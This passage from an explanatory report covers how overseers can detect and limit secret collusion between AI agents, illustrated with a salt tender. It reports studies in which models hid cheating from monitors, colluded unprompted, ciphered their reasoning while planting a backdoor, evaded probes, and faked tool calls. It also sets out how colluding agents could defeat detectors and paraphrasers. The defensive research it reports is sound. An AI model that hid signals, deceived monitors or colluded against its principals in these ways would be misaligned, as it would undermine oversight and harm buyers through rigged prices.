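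Pressure to avoid a monitor can also lead a model to omit information instead of encoding it. When Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. An agent working alone can hide its plans this way, but two agents that need to agree on a price have to convey something to each other.

The doubts apply less to agents from a single developer, such as those on the July message board, because they may have trained together and been rewarded for each other's success. Suppliers could also create the pressure by training their agents on the profits from past tenders. If A and B both did this while bidding against each other every week, their agents would be playing something close to Lewis's game. They would learn slowly, since each tender gives only one result.

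## Detecting a private code from messages, actions and activations

Agents that develop a code by trial and error leave no codebook to find, so an overseer has to infer the code from what the agents write, what they do next, or what happens inside their models. A platform operator usually has only the messages and the results. An overseer that can also rerun an agent or record its internal state can use better methods, but rival firms will rarely allow that access.

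### Messages and results over many tenders

Suppose A's agent uses the order of the weekdays in its delivery notes to tell B's agent which of them should win. A single note shows nothing. After 40 tenders, the operator can compare the notes with the results:

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday first | 16 | 4 |
| Thursday first | 4 | 16 |

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing helps to predict another:

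I = Σ p(*x*, *y*) log₂ (p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*))).

Here p(*x*, *y*) is the share of tenders with weekday order *x* and winner *y*, p(*x*) is the share with order *x*, and p(*y*) is the share with winner *y*. If the order and the winner were unrelated, every ratio would be 1 and the total would be zero. In this table the total is about 0.28 bits per tender, compared with one bit if the order always matched the winner.

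Ghanem makes mutual information the main signal in a proposed detector for platforms where no firm can inspect another's models. The detector also tests whether it matters who wrote the notes. The overseer counts how often A's notes match the winner, then repeats the count after each of many random swaps of the suppliers' names. Suppose A's real notes match in 32 of the 40 tenders, while the shuffled versions match in 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The real count is then almost four standard deviations above the shuffled average, which would be unusual for a shuffled version. Ghanem adds measures of unusual wording, message timing and patterns of tool use, because agents that avoid one channel may use another.

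These tests can raise false alarms in an honest market. If A's agent writes that it is short of salt, the note will predict that A loses, but the note is neither hidden nor improper. A supplier with a depot next to the city will also win more often than its rivals, so swapping the names changes the results even if nobody is colluding. Ghanem sets the alarm threshold using runs that are known to be honest, which a real operator may not have. If the operator's past tenders include undiscovered cartels, the operator will treat the cartels' behavior as normal.

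This detector's performance is still unknown because Ghanem labels every performance figure in the paper an illustrative placeholder. An earlier detector, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), also relies on mutual information across repeated runs. According to Ghanem, Tailor tested it only on agents without tools and on a fixed family of codes.

Agents can weaken all such tests by spreading a message over several sessions, so that each session contains too little to notice. Ghanem suggests linking an agent's sessions through a stable identifier, in which case authentication would help the overseer. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

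### Measuring the damage

An overseer can also ignore the code and measure how much the agents' choices harm the result of their task. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as allocating software tickets or transferring hospital patients. Each task has a formula that scores the agents' joint choices. Regret is the score the agents reach in normal operation minus the score they reach when a group of two or more deviates. The researchers treat the group as collusive if regret exceeds a chosen threshold. A language model separately reads the agents' conversations and rates them for collusion.

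Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude, but the agents' actions often did not match their words. Some agents planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only the conversations will flag plans that have no effect, and one that measures only regret will miss failed attempts.

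A low score can also have an innocent cause, such as a misunderstanding or poor planning. The message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion could be ordinary coordination. One agent claims the job of copying posters, suggests that its partner take a different job, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work.

In the salt tender, regret would be £12,000, the difference between the rigged price of £72,000 and the honest price of £60,000. But the operator sees only the £72,000 and has to estimate the honest price from costs that suppliers keep secret. Researchers who build a task can work out what honest agents would have done.

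### What the partner can extract and an outsider cannot

If the operator can show a message to agents of its choice, it can test whether the message is more useful to the suspected partner than to anyone else. This is the idea behind the steganographic gap, which Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define by comparing two agents. The Receiver may know the code. The Sentinel is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not. The overseer gives both a task with a known correct answer, first without the message and then with it, and compares how much each improves:

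gap = (Receiver's score with message − without) − (Sentinel's score with message − without).

Suppose B's agent and an outsider each try to predict who will win the salt tender, and each is right 50% of the time without A's note. With the note, B's agent is right 95% of the time and the outsider 55%. B's agent has gained 45 percentage points and the outsider 5, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing this gap by the 45 points B's agent gained gives a normalised gap of 0.89, which means that about 89% of the note's useful information was available only to B's agent.

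The method does not require the overseer to know how honest agents normally write, so it can work even when a message carrying hidden information is statistically indistinguishable from an honest one and no monitor that sees only messages could do better than chance. It does require the Receiver to use the hidden information in the chosen task.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models whose written reasoning served as messages to themselves, rather than on separate agents. In one experiment, they trained models to track coin flips using code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". The normalised gap between the second model and an outsider trained without code words was 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the outsider was the first model, which knew "Sun" and "Moon". Giving ordinary models more time to think also narrowed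 the gap, because they worked out the code words more often.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a backdoor in a program. Both agents had to recover the secret input that would activate the backdoor. The gap between them grew as GPT-4.1 received more training in the cipher. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 did better than outsiders based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they shared habits with the writer. An overseer that picks an outsider from the same model family may therefore underestimate how private a code is.

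The choice of task matters at least as much. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers alone. The outsider could still answer the math questions, so the gap was near zero. But the gap was large when the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. Similarly, an operator that asks who will win the tender could miss a code that reveals how much salt A has. Anwar and colleagues suggest running a range of tasks, each aimed at a known threat.

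An outsider that is weaker than the partner can cause the overseer to raise a false alarm or miss a code. If the outsider is too weak to understand plain text, ordinary messages will look steganographic. If it starts from a lower score, it may gain more than the partner from the open part of a message, which can hide the effect of a code. In one experiment, a model assessed loan applications and used a positive or negative tone to signal its decision. The partner and the outsider both reached 88% accuracy with its summaries, but the outsider had started lower, so the normalised gap was −1. The researchers correctly concluded that the tone was not a secret code, since any capable model could read it, but the −1 mostly reflects the difference in starting scores.

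The partner can also sandbag, deliberately doing badly on the task to hide what it understood. And the method misses information whose effects come later, such as a hint in March about a tender in November.

### Rewording a message and comparing reactions

An agent can understand a code without acting on it, so a steganographic gap may incriminate an agent that did nothing wrong. Denamganaï's Partner-Outsider Positive Listening measures the suspected partner's own actions instead. It applies the idea of positive listening to recorded exchanges:

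1. The overseer picks a moment at which the suspected partner received a message and then set a price, and retrieves the full prompt the partner had at that point.
2. A language model rewords the message but keeps its meaning. "Supply looks steady" might become "The market seems well stocked".
3. The overseer reruns the partner five times with the original message and five times with the reworded one, and records whether it lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
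4. It does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and public history but none of the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
5. For each agent, it calculates how far the actions shifted, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. If the partner lowers its price in four of five runs with the original message but in only one of five with the new wording, and otherwise holds, the shift is 0.6.
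6. It reruns each agent another five times with the original message to see how much the actions vary by chance, and subtracts that amount.
7. It subtracts the outsider's shift from the partner's and averages the result over many such moments.

Denamganaï tried this in the simulated auction where the first letter of one seller's message told another seller whether to hold or lower its price. The test covered 40 moments in each of five conditions, and each condition had ten markets. In the fifth condition, the first seller also stated an intention in plain words, which agreed with the code in some hours and contradicted it in others. The table shows these two kinds of hours separately, although they come from the same ten markets. Its last column gives the verdicts of a message-only monitor, a language model that read every seller's messages.

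| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention in plain words | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, plus plain words that agree with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
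| Code, plus plain words that contradict it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. In the markets with a code, rewording changed the partner's prices but had almost no effect on the outsider's.

The message-only monitor was much less useful. When it read only the first seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 44 markets, including nine of the ten in which no seller had been told to collude, and it never named the pair that shared the code. Denamganaï treats those nine as false alarms because their sellers had no agreement. But those sellers openly discussed price floors, which Agrawal and colleagues would probably have counted as collusion in their version of the auction, so the monitor may have been right about some of the nine.

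This is good evidence that the test works on a simple code, but the setting was favourable. The code appeared in the partner's own notes at all 40 moments sampled in the coded markets where the first seller stated no intention. An overseer that had those notes for the replay could have found the code by reading them. The test would be more useful for a code that agents had learned without writing it down. But if the code were stored in the weights of a model that the outsider shared, the outsider would react to it too, and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding outsiders that run on other companies' models, but this is untested.

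The test cannot detect a code carried by meaning. If a remark about the weather means "hold" and a remark about transport means "lower", a faithful rewording preserves the signal, so the partner's actions stay the same. Colluders who know about the test could switch to such a code. They could also put the signal in earlier messages, because the test changes only the latest one.

Denamganaï warns that colluders could also authenticate their messages, so that the partner obeys only wording it can verify. A hidden tag on the wording would probably not hide the collusion from a replay, because the replay includes the original message, which would still pass the check and change the partner's price. To behave innocently whenever someone reran it, the partner would also have to recognise the replay, for example by requiring a fresh nonce for each message and checking it against something outside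 the recorded prompt.

### Looking inside the models

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for collusion in groups of agents and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test the probes.

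The researchers trained the probes on simulated committees of four agents, which discussed a decision and voted on it. They ran each of 50 scenarios, ranging from medicine to military affairs, once with honest agents and once with two colluders, which were told to steer the vote and had a private channel for planning. Training found the direction *d* in activation space that best separated colluders from honest agents. An agent with activations *z* gets the score *z* · *d*, which is higher the more its activations resemble a colluder's.

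The overseer still has to combine the agents' scores into a verdict on the group. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0. One method takes the highest score, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 1.9. This method assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, because sending and reading hidden signals may change how agents process the same conversation. No method was best on every task. Rose and colleagues argue that this is expected, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is in each of them.

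The researchers then tried the probes on blackjack, where one agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. Each pair invented its own code before the game. The standard measure here is AUROC, the chance that a random colluding run scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1, although the probes' training data included no card games. Reading the table talk was far less effective. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour. A Claude Sonnet model given examples from the probes' training data caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

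Oxford Engineering reports that the probes worked without retraining in other unfamiliar scenarios, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news, but less reliably. These tests covered 36 honest and 36 colluding runs, too few to show how the probes would do at a strict false-alarm rate, since a single false alarm among 36 honest runs is already almost 3%. Rose and colleagues also tried environments where collusion arose without instruction. In one of them, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a probe would have been especially useful, but the probes transferred only partly.

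In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found a more basic problem with the committee results. In NARCBench every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. They reran the committees with some agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. A probe trained by the published method could not tell these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once they removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' prompts. The probe's unfamiliarity with the altered inputs may have caused part of this fall.

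On a trading platform, this weakness could hurt honest suppliers. If a rival invites B's agent to fix prices, a probe might flag B's agent even if it refuses.

NARCBench also scored the committees after they had voted, when a successful plot was already visible. Mohsin and Rahman showed that simply checking whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option gave an AUROC of 0.99 at that stage but was useless before the vote.

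Some evidence suggests that activations also reflect an agent's decision whether to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe to tell the two choices apart. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instructions. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples did not help. In another test, they trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights and left it out of the prompt. The probes separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the probes respond to more than the text of an instruction. But with the old alarm threshold, the stronger probe also flagged between 21% and 28% of honest runs.

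The probes did not always beat a text monitor. In episodes from another study where agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89. Warning the agents about the monitor and telling colluders to evade it reduced the share of attempts the probe caught from 87% to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

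### Why rivals will not share activations

On the salt platform, nobody could easily use a probe on both suppliers' agents. Recording activations requires control of the system that runs the model. Oxford Engineering points out that developers have this control over their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. But if A rents a closed model over the internet, A cannot record its activations, even for A's own use.

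A supplier that runs its own model would have good reason to refuse access to its agent's activations. The agent has the supplier's costs and lowest price, and someone could train another probe to look for them. A supplier that was fixing prices could also send recordings from a different, honest agent, so the operator would need attestation that the recordings came from the agent that made the bid.

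An AI company that rents models to both A and B could in principle probe both agents, but it would have to search its own customers' confidential negotiations. As a compromise, Ghanem suggests that principals willing to cooperate give an auditor limited, supervised access to activations. That could suit companies that share a supply chain, but it is less likely to catch two suppliers that both profit from the collusion.

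### Rare collusion and false alarms

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a platform's 100,000 yearly exchanges are collusive, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest exchanges. It will flag 90 collusive exchanges and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be correct.

The table varies these assumptions. The last two rows use the detection rates Mohsin and Rahman measured for the best version of their probe trained on agents' own choices, as if those rates would hold on a real platform.

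| Share of exchanges that are collusive | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 24% | 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few colluders. Even if the detector in the first row caught all 100 collusive exchanges, only 9% of its alerts would be right. An AUROC close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a detector is usable, because AUROC doesn't measure how many colluders the detector catches at a very low false-alarm rate. Measuring detection at such a low rate also takes a lot of honest data. Mohsin and Rahman needed 3,894 honest and look-alike runs to measure it at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which allows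 only about four false alarms across those runs.

An overseer can do better by combining evidence from many exchanges between the same two agents. In a general method described by Rose and colleagues, the overseer starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each exchange by a number that would average no more than 1 if the agents were honest. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest pair's total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the overseer watches.

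Suppose the operator suspects that the order of the weekdays in A's notes signals the winner. It expects the order to match the winner 50% of the time if the suppliers are honest and 90% of the time if they are using the code. Starting from 1, it multiplies the total by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 after each match and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after each mismatch. Eight matches in a row bring the total to 110, which is enough to raise an alarm.

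Suppose the 100,000 exchanges come from 1,000 pairs of suppliers with 100 exchanges each, and one pair colludes every time. An alarm threshold of 100 would produce up to ten false alarms on average. If the operator raises the threshold to 10,000, the expected number falls to at most 0.1. A pair that followed the code nine times in ten would still reach 10,000 after about 25 exchanges on average.

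The guarantee holds only if the operator is right about honest behaviour. If A's depot opens on Tuesdays and A can also bid lower on those days, honest notes will match the winner more than half the time. The operator must also choose the suspected signal before looking at the data. If it tries 1,000 possible signals, it must raise the threshold a thousandfold to keep the same guarantee, which takes about 19 more exchanges. Two suppliers that meet in a few salt tenders each winter may not produce that many in ten years.

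## Letting agents authenticate while an overseer watches

An operator that will never see enough tenders to detect a code can still try to design the platform so that a code is hard to use. A pessimist would reply that no design can succeed as long as the agents authenticate. The argument has four premises:

1. Authentication tells an agent who its partner is.
2. Every free choice an agent makes can carry information.
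3. A few bits are enough to collude.
4. A well-made code is invisible in the messages.

The pessimist concludes that an overseer can't allow authentication without also allowing secret signals.

### Testing the premises

Authentication tells an agent who its partner is, but a platform can control who learns an agent's identity. The city needs to know which offers come from supplier A, but supplier B doesn't. If each supplier proves its identity to the platform and then bids under a random number, B's agent gets no proof of which messages come from A. This protection is weak in a small market. If a region has only two salt suppliers, each will guess who the other bidder is, and a recognition sign in a note could confirm the guess.

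Every free choice can carry information, but a platform can remove many of those choices. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. A small open-weight model read invented incident reports and wrote short messages, which a second program used to send each incident to one of 16 destinations. Each report also contained a private bit unrelated to the destination. The sender leaked this bit by drafting 16 ordinary messages and sending the first one that a public rule converted into the right bit. Anyone who knew the rule could recover the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy barely changed (98.6% instead of 98.9%).

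The researchers then added a filter that replaced each message with a fixed string for its destination. The receiver made the same decisions as before, but recovery of the private bit fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The filter works even if the two agents share a secret key, because the sender can get information past it only by naming a wrong destination. In the experiment, 1.4% of incidents went to the wrong destination, which limits the leak to 0.028 bits per message when the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

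A tender is harder to protect than an incident, which has a correct destination, because nobody outside A knows what A's price should have been. Requiring prices in whole thousands of pounds limits how much hidden information the price can carry, but can't reduce that amount to nearly zero.

A few bits can be enough to collude, though not always. Schroeder de Witt argues that a single bit can do great damage, but says that limiting a channel's capacity limits the harm if the sender isn't strategic, if the agents have no shared sense of which fact matters most, or if the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in that fact. The last condition is nearly impossible to meet when the fact is a yes or a no, such as whether A will bid at all.

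Hidden bits also have to arrive in time. A signal that B's agent reads after the deadline can't change B's bid in this tender, although it can influence the next one. And a signal doesn't bind the partner, which can still use it to undercut the sender.

The claim that a good code is invisible holds up well when the overseer only reads messages. Pandey and colleagues prove a strong version of it for a single exchange. In their proof, the overseer knows exactly how often honest agents send each message, and the agents it watches match those frequencies perfectly. Unless the private facts or the messages never vary, the amount leaked could still be anything from zero to a maximum that depends on the distributions of the facts and the messages. In the weekday code, for example, the overseer can't tell whether the order of the days reveals A's stock unless it knows how much salt A had when its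 agent wrote each note.

An auditor with access to such private facts can do much better. In the routing experiment, a monitor that knew the private bits and the code flagged every batch of 16 leaking messages, with about 3% false alarms. But Pandey and colleagues show that if the agents share a fresh secret key bit for each message, the messages can look normal even to an auditor that knows every private fact. The overseer would then have to look at what the partner does with the information.

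The pessimist's premises are therefore mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because only the claim about partners concerns authentication. If the platform abolished every key and signature, A's agent could still choose its price, its wording and when to bid.

Authentication's contribution is narrower. It assures A's agent that it is dealing with B's agent and not with a regulator or a mimic. With published encryption keys, the agents don't need to share a secret beforehand. Signatures make orders credible, as they did on the July message board, and let an agent keep track of who broke a promise. Signatures and credentials can also carry hidden messages, but a platform can remove most of that capacity with fixed formats and a suitable signature scheme.

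Authentication also helps the overseer. It lets an investigator connect a supplier's behaviour across many tenders, and a fine achieves little if the supplier can return the next day under another name. Banning authentication would deprive the overseer of some tools and expose the city to impostors, yet leave most of the capacity for secret signals in place. An overseer can't rule out such signals as long as agents have useful choices to make, whether or not they authenticate, but it can limit how many bits get through, who can read them and when.

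### Why signatures and rewording conflict

Forms can't replace all text. A supplier may need to explain a late delivery or ask whether a lorry can reach the depot. The operator could destroy codes hidden in the wording by paraphrasing each message before passing it on.

But a signature covers the exact text. Suppose A's agent signs "We can deliver on Tuesday or Thursday" and the operator changes it to "Delivery is possible on Thursday or Tuesday". A's signature no longer matches, and the city's agent can't tell this harmless edit from a forgery. It seems the operator can't clean a message without removing the city's proof that A wrote it.

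A mediator offers a way out:

1. A's agent signs its message and sends it to the mediator.
2. The mediator checks the signature, the certificate and the delegation.
3. It rewords the text but keeps every price, quantity and date.
4. It signs the new text, together with a statement that A sent the original, and passes both on.
5. It stores the original and A's signature in case of a dispute.

The city's agent can verify the mediator's signature, but it no longer has evidence directly from A. It has to trust the mediator not to invent offers or accidentally change their meaning. If the mediator changed "delivery by Friday" to "delivery from Friday", the city could be left without salt for a week. The mediator also reads everything, and a corrupt one could put its own signals into the new wording. Desmedt's warden, which mixes random numbers into a proof of identity, requires much less trust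 because it can't forge A's messages.

The stored original offers some protection against a mediator that invents an offer, because A can deny the offer and the mediator can't produce A's signature on it. But the mediator must not show B the original signature, or even a hash of the original text. A's agent could make small changes to its message until the hash began with the sixteen bits it wanted to send. That would take about 65,000 attempts on average, which a computer can make in under a second.

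The mediator could instead return the reworded text to A's agent for a new signature. A would then be bound only by words its agent had accepted. But the agent could send one bit each time by accepting or refusing, and it could hide more bits in the new signature unless the scheme allows only one valid signature per message.

Separating the terms of the contract from the explanation is usually simpler. The price, quantity and delivery date go into a form that permits only one way to write each value. A signs the form, and nobody changes it. The mediator rewords the explanation, which has no legal force. This works as long as the explanation contains nothing that the city needs to enforce.

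Cryptography can sometimes replace a mediator. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) studies how parties can get the same result by communicating among themselves. It notes that three companies in a negotiation could hire an auditing firm, but groups that form and change quickly on the internet may not have time to find one they trust. Without a mediator, the parties rely on the system that certifies their keys. However, the method assumes private lines that nobody can intercept, which an overseer of rival suppliers can't allow.

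### How well rewording works

In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt reported that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing kept even the best codes they had found to at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. This is more encouraging for the problem they studied, a model that hides its reasoning, than for a tender, because reasoning takes many bits and collusion in a tender can take very few. At that rate, the sixteen bits in the salt example would fit into about 900 words, and the one-bit message "A wins this one" into about 55.

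Motwani and colleagues point out that even a perfect paraphraser, which turned all texts with the same meaning into the same standard text, would leave agents able to hide information in their choice of what to say. If A's agent can truthfully mention any one of eight details about its delivery, its choice carries three bits, and a faithful rewording preserves them. The researchers add that paraphrasing often makes agents worse at their tasks.

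Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing on the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that had learned to reveal a malicious network connection through summaries of a public report. Some of the agents' signals differed only slightly in wording. In one game, "the investigation team remains assigned" meant one connection and "the assigned team continues investigating" meant another. When a separate Sol agent reworded the final summaries, the receivers' accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

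Paraphrasing was less effective when it began with the first message. All three pairs tested this way still developed a code, and after 60 rounds they were right 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time. Comparable pairs without paraphrasing reached 100%. The agents presumably settled on differences that the paraphraser tended to preserve. Three pairs are a small sample, but the result suggests that tests on codes already in use overstate how well paraphrasing works.

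The paraphraser also altered some facts, for instance by describing available logs as under active review. A similar error in a delivery note could do the city more harm than the leak would. These errors don't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because among 28 rewordings that kept the facts of an accurate original, the receivers' correct answers still fell from 28 to 12.

Feedback probably matters as much as wording. In a simpler version of the game, the sender chose among four prepared sentences, and after eight rounds some pairs were no longer told whether their guesses were right. They finished about 29 percentage points below pairs that kept getting feedback. A salt tender gives feedback only once, when the city announces the winner. The operator might also like to clear the agents' memories between tenders, but it doesn't control B's records.

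A paraphraser is more effective when it targets the type of code in use. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) hid information in the kinds of steps a model took in its written reasoning instead of in its choice of words. Across four model families, these codes survived a strong paraphraser better than keyword-based codes did, but a paraphraser that accounted for the strategy blocked much of the hidden communication. A mediator can prepare for published codes in this way, but less easily for a code that two agents worked out during last winter's tenders.

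Rewording is worth doing when text has to pass between rivals. The platform gains more by having less such text.

### Other ways to let agents prove themselves

The alternatives protect against different things, so a platform would normally combine several.

| Design | Effect on hidden signals | What stays private | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured forms | Remove choices of wording but not of price or date | Nothing beyond what encryption protects | Suppliers can't offer unusual terms |
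| Declared conventions | Make an undeclared code a breach but don't prevent one | Nothing beyond what encryption protects | Someone has to maintain and check the list |
| Logs signed outside the agent | Preserve evidence but block nothing | The content, if the log stores only hashes | An independent party has to hold a copy |
| Disclosure to an auditor only | Lets the auditor compare messages with private facts | Each supplier's secrets, from its rivals | All sides have to trust the auditor |
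| Zero-knowledge proofs | Show that a price followed a registered rule | Costs and other inputs | Heavy computation for large models |
| Rules with penalties | Make collusion less profitable, whatever the code | Depends on the evidence required | Enforcement, and fines on innocent firms |

A rule requiring declared conventions would let agents use shorthand if they registered what each expression means. Agents could keep their messages short, and the overseer could translate them. An agent could still give a registered phrase a second, secret meaning. But using any unregistered code would itself be a breach, so an investigator wouldn't have to argue about whether it was allowed.

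A log is useful only if the agent can't alter it. METR found fake tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the July incident. One technique made the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In Nguyen and Husain's design, software outside the agent records each database read and write that it allows. Each entry names the agent, model, time and tool, and includes a hash of the previous entry. The organisation then signs the entry. Anyone who later changes an entry, or removes one from the middle, breaks the chain of hashes.

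This design needs two additions before rivals can rely on it. First, an outsider should regularly store the latest hash, because if A keeps its own log and holds the key that signs it, A can rewrite the whole chain to leave out entries it wants to hide. Second, the software that keeps the log should add a secret random number to each message before hashing it. The log contains only hashes of what the agent sent, to keep the content private, but without the random number, anyone who sees the log can hash every plausible price and look for a match. Encryption without randomness has the same weakness.

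A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A could prove that it calculated its price from a formula registered before the tender and a cost also fixed in advance, while keeping the cost secret. If the formula has no input for rivals' messages, hidden signals during the tender can't affect the price. Nguyen and Husain mention BAID, a system that uses such proofs to show which program an agent runs.

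These proofs don't show that A reported its true cost, and two suppliers that conspire beforehand can register formulas that produce rigged prices. The proofs are practical for a short formula but require far more computation for a language model with billions of parameters. A's agent could also hide a message in the random numbers a proof uses, unless the platform prevents it from choosing those numbers.

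### Rules that carry penalties

An overseer can punish the result of collusion without reading the code. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two products. In every round, each firm's agent decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival.

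The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far firm specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected under competition. In the first of three conditions, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, a public file called a governance graph listed the standings a firm could have (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what would move it from one to another. A simple program checked the market results, and a second program applied the penalties. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.

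| Average over 90 runs each | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score, 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scored 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, and the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the score in all six combinations of models, but with frequent punishment, including 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Only nine of the 90 runs passed without any action. The agents mostly responded to penalties rather than being deterred from the start.

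The size of the improvement should be treated with some caution. The researchers scored collusion using the same two measures that the enforcement program monitored, concentration and specialisation. Agents that learned to stay below the alarm thresholds would have looked more competitive even if they had found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds. The agents also received a notice about their standing in each round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

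The study gives a simple condition for deterrence. Let Δπ be the extra profit from colluding, *p* the chance that evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* the expected loss when it does. Collusion doesn't pay if

*pS* ≥ Δπ.

In the salt tender, rigging earns A an extra £12,000. If authorities detect one cartel in five, the highest rate the CMA's figures suggest, the penalty must be at least £60,000 to deter A, which is the full price of the contract without rigging. A £50,000 penalty is enough only if the chance of detection is at least 24%. Better logs and reliable identities can therefore partly substitute for a larger fine by making detection more likely.

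Penalties based on results will sometimes punish innocent firms. A supplier whose only rival has run out of salt may charge a high price without any agreement. A platform could automatically start an audit when it sees an unusual pattern of prices, and fine a supplier only if the audit finds a breach.

### Who should oversee rivals

The city has the strongest motive to look for collusion, but if it could read the suppliers' logs, it would learn the lowest price each would accept. A supplier acting as overseer would learn the same about its rival.

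But no single party needs to see everything. The operator can check keys, forms and deadlines without knowing anyone's costs. An independent auditor can hold the key to the suppliers' encrypted logs and open them only after an alarm or in a random sample of tenders. The auditor should tell the city whether a supplier broke a rule, but nothing about its costs. The regulator can receive all the bids after the award, including the losing ones, and compare them across cities.

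The city should probably appoint and pay the auditor, since an auditor paid by the suppliers would have a reason to overlook their cartel. The auditor also creates a new risk because it holds both rivals' secrets. If it uses one AI agent to read both suppliers' logs, that agent could pass information between them. Using a separate agent for each supplier, allowed to send only a fixed set of findings to a human auditor, would reduce this risk.

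The city should also decide the format of the messages. Schroeder de Witt recalls a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A program that processes a customer's confidential data could reveal some of it to the program's owner through the exact amount of the bill. In the solution that Schroeder de Witt compares to modern procurement systems, the customer writes the bill and the owner can only accept or reject it. This gives the potential victim control of the channel and leaves the other side only one bit to send. The city can't set A's price in a tender, but it can write the form and leave as few blanks as possible.

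### The salt tender under a complete design

A platform that combined these measures could run the salt tender as follows:

1. **Registration.** The operator checks each supplier's certificate and its agent's delegation, and gives each agent a random bidder number. It doesn't reveal who else has registered.
2. **Questions.** At a fixed time, the operator publishes answers to ten standard questions, whether or not anyone asked them. The city answers any other question, and a mediator rewords the question and the answer before all suppliers see them.
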